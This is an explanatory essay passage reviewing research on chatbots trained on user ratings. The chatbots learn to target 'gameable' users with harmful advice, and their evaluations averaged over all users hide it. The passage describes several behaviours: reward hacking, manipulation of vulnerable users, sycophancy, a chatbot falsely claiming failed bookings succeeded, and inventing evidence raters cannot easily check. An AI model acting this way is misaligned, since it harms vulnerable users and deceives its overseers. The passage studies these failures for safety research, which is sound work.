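Averaging an evaluation over all users could easily hide this targeting. If a chatbot went from never to always giving harmful advice to 2% of users, its overall rate of harmful advice would rise by only 2 percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training.

The word "gullible" in a user's notes might have prompted the behavior, so the researchers tried other signals in tests where half the users were gameable. In one version, the only sign of a gameable user was that they liked red instead of blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior even faster than with the original notes, so it didn't need to recognize gullibility. A feature that predicted the ratings was enough.

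In another version, both groups opened the conversation identically, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. The harm was still selective, but more of it reached users who weren't gameable.

All of these users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can produce but doesn't measure how many real users would give them.

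### The follow-up with 11 models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether this result holds across models. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with three runs in each of three settings. Half of the simulated users were gameable. An AI judge scored how harmful each reply was from 1 to 10, and the measure of targeting was the difference in average harm between replies to gameable users and replies to the others.

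The effect of model size depended on the setting. The table gives rank correlations between model size and the largest difference during training, so a positive number means that larger models tended to target gameable users more.

| Setting | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Therapy for an existing problem | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

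To find out why the two advice settings differed, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the first-time advice setting more like therapy. Telling the model it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only when they also described the users' traits openly and stopped gameable users from writing in a distinctive, validation-seeking style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting subtle signs of what a user wants to hear.

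Models could earn reward while giving harmful advice, but they did not have to give it. In the therapy setting, larger models earned high ratings with much less harm, and in both advice settings, asking the user questions also tended to raise the reward. Safety training before the experiment appears to have reduced the targeting of gameable users. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it targeted these users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no targeting.

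The models' initial behavior did not predict the difference between users. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all began the therapy setting with no difference, but one later developed a larger difference than the other two. Training may not have created this behavior. The researchers checked only 100 responses per setting from the starting models, so they could have missed a rare harmful reply that training then made common.

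Three of the paper's authors rated 150 responses, and the AI judge's scores agreed with their ratings about as closely as the three agreed with one another. The simulated ratings used as the reward have weaker support, because a second language model's ratings often differed from them.

### Does targeting need intention?

A skeptic can reply that the chatbot is only giving the response that earns the most reward for each prompt. The reweighting formula supports this. Suppose the starting policy gives harmful encouragement 1% of the time to every user. Gameable users rate it 5 points above sound advice, and other users rate it 5 points below. At β = 1, the ideal policy encourages harm in 60% of conversations with gameable users and in fewer than one in 10,000 with the others. Selecting responses by their reward on each prompt is therefore enough to produce targeting, without any new behavior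 or plan.

The trained chatbot has to respond to new users before they rate it, so it must have learned to connect signs in the conversation with the kind of reply that earns approval. The experiment with favorite colors suggests that this doesn't require an intention, since a learned association between red and encouragement would be enough.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training, but it may never act on that incentive, as with the larger models in the therapy setting. To have intent, the system must behave as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective.

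One way to test for targeting is to change which behaviors win approval and see whether the system adapts. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat a system as an agent, roughly, if it would change its behavior when its actions had different effects. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system probably has intent if it adapts in ways that preserve its influence over a person.

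Williams and colleagues saw this kind of adaptation in a setting where a chatbot's attempts to book tickets always failed. The chatbot first learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When another model filtered such lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. But it changed through further training, so it was the training process that adapted. To test whether the finished chatbot adapts, a researcher would have to keep its weights fixed and tell it, for instance, that a user who seems gullible gives high ratings only for candid advice. If it kept encouraging the harmful habit, a fixed association would be the better explanation. If it stopped, it might be pursuing approval, or just following a hint about what the user wanted.

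The chatbots' written reasoning is of little help in judging whether they targeted raters' weaknesses. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The skeptic is right that the experiments don't establish intention, but the chatbot's behavior still depended on the user's weakness. Intention matters more for predicting what a model will do in a new situation. A model with a fixed association should fail when the old signs stop predicting approval, while one that pursues approval could look for another way to get it.

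### Users and paid raters

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its output, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can learn only tricks that work on average across raters. But a user reveals a lot during a conversation, and many services also store notes from earlier conversations.

Suppose a trick gains a points of reward with a susceptible person and loses b points with anyone else. If a share s of people are susceptible, using the trick on everyone pays only when

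s × a > (1 − s) × b

When s is 2%, the trick is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 49 times the loss. Now suppose the conversation contains a sign that appears with 90% of susceptible users and 5% of others. Of the users who show the sign, 27% are susceptible, so using the trick on them is worthwhile if the gain is more than about 2.7 times the loss. With a perfect sign, any gain is enough. Keeping raters anonymous is thus somewhat like keeping the measure secret, which Garrabrant suggests as a remedy for human adversaries.

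Developers have found similar problems with feedback from real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in a live service, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. Users often gave one at the end of a conversation, when flattery and polite goodbyes are common, and they gave far more positive ratings in some kinds of conversation than in others. A model could therefore predict ratings well from the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply. The developers did not train directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

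In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

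Users and raters are not always distinct. Some developers ask paid raters to talk to the model before judging it, which gives the model clues about each rater. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters only judged finished outputs, so the model could not single out those easiest to mislead.

Even when raters are anonymous, a model can use the question to predict what they are likely to have trouble checking. It could learn to answer carefully when the facts are easy to check and to invent evidence when checking would take an hour. To test for this, an experimenter could train a model on both kinds of question, then ask it new questions of similar difficulty, some with a short source text and some with a long one. If the model invented more quotations with the long texts, and the starting policy did not show the same difference, that would suggest it had adjusted to what raters can check.
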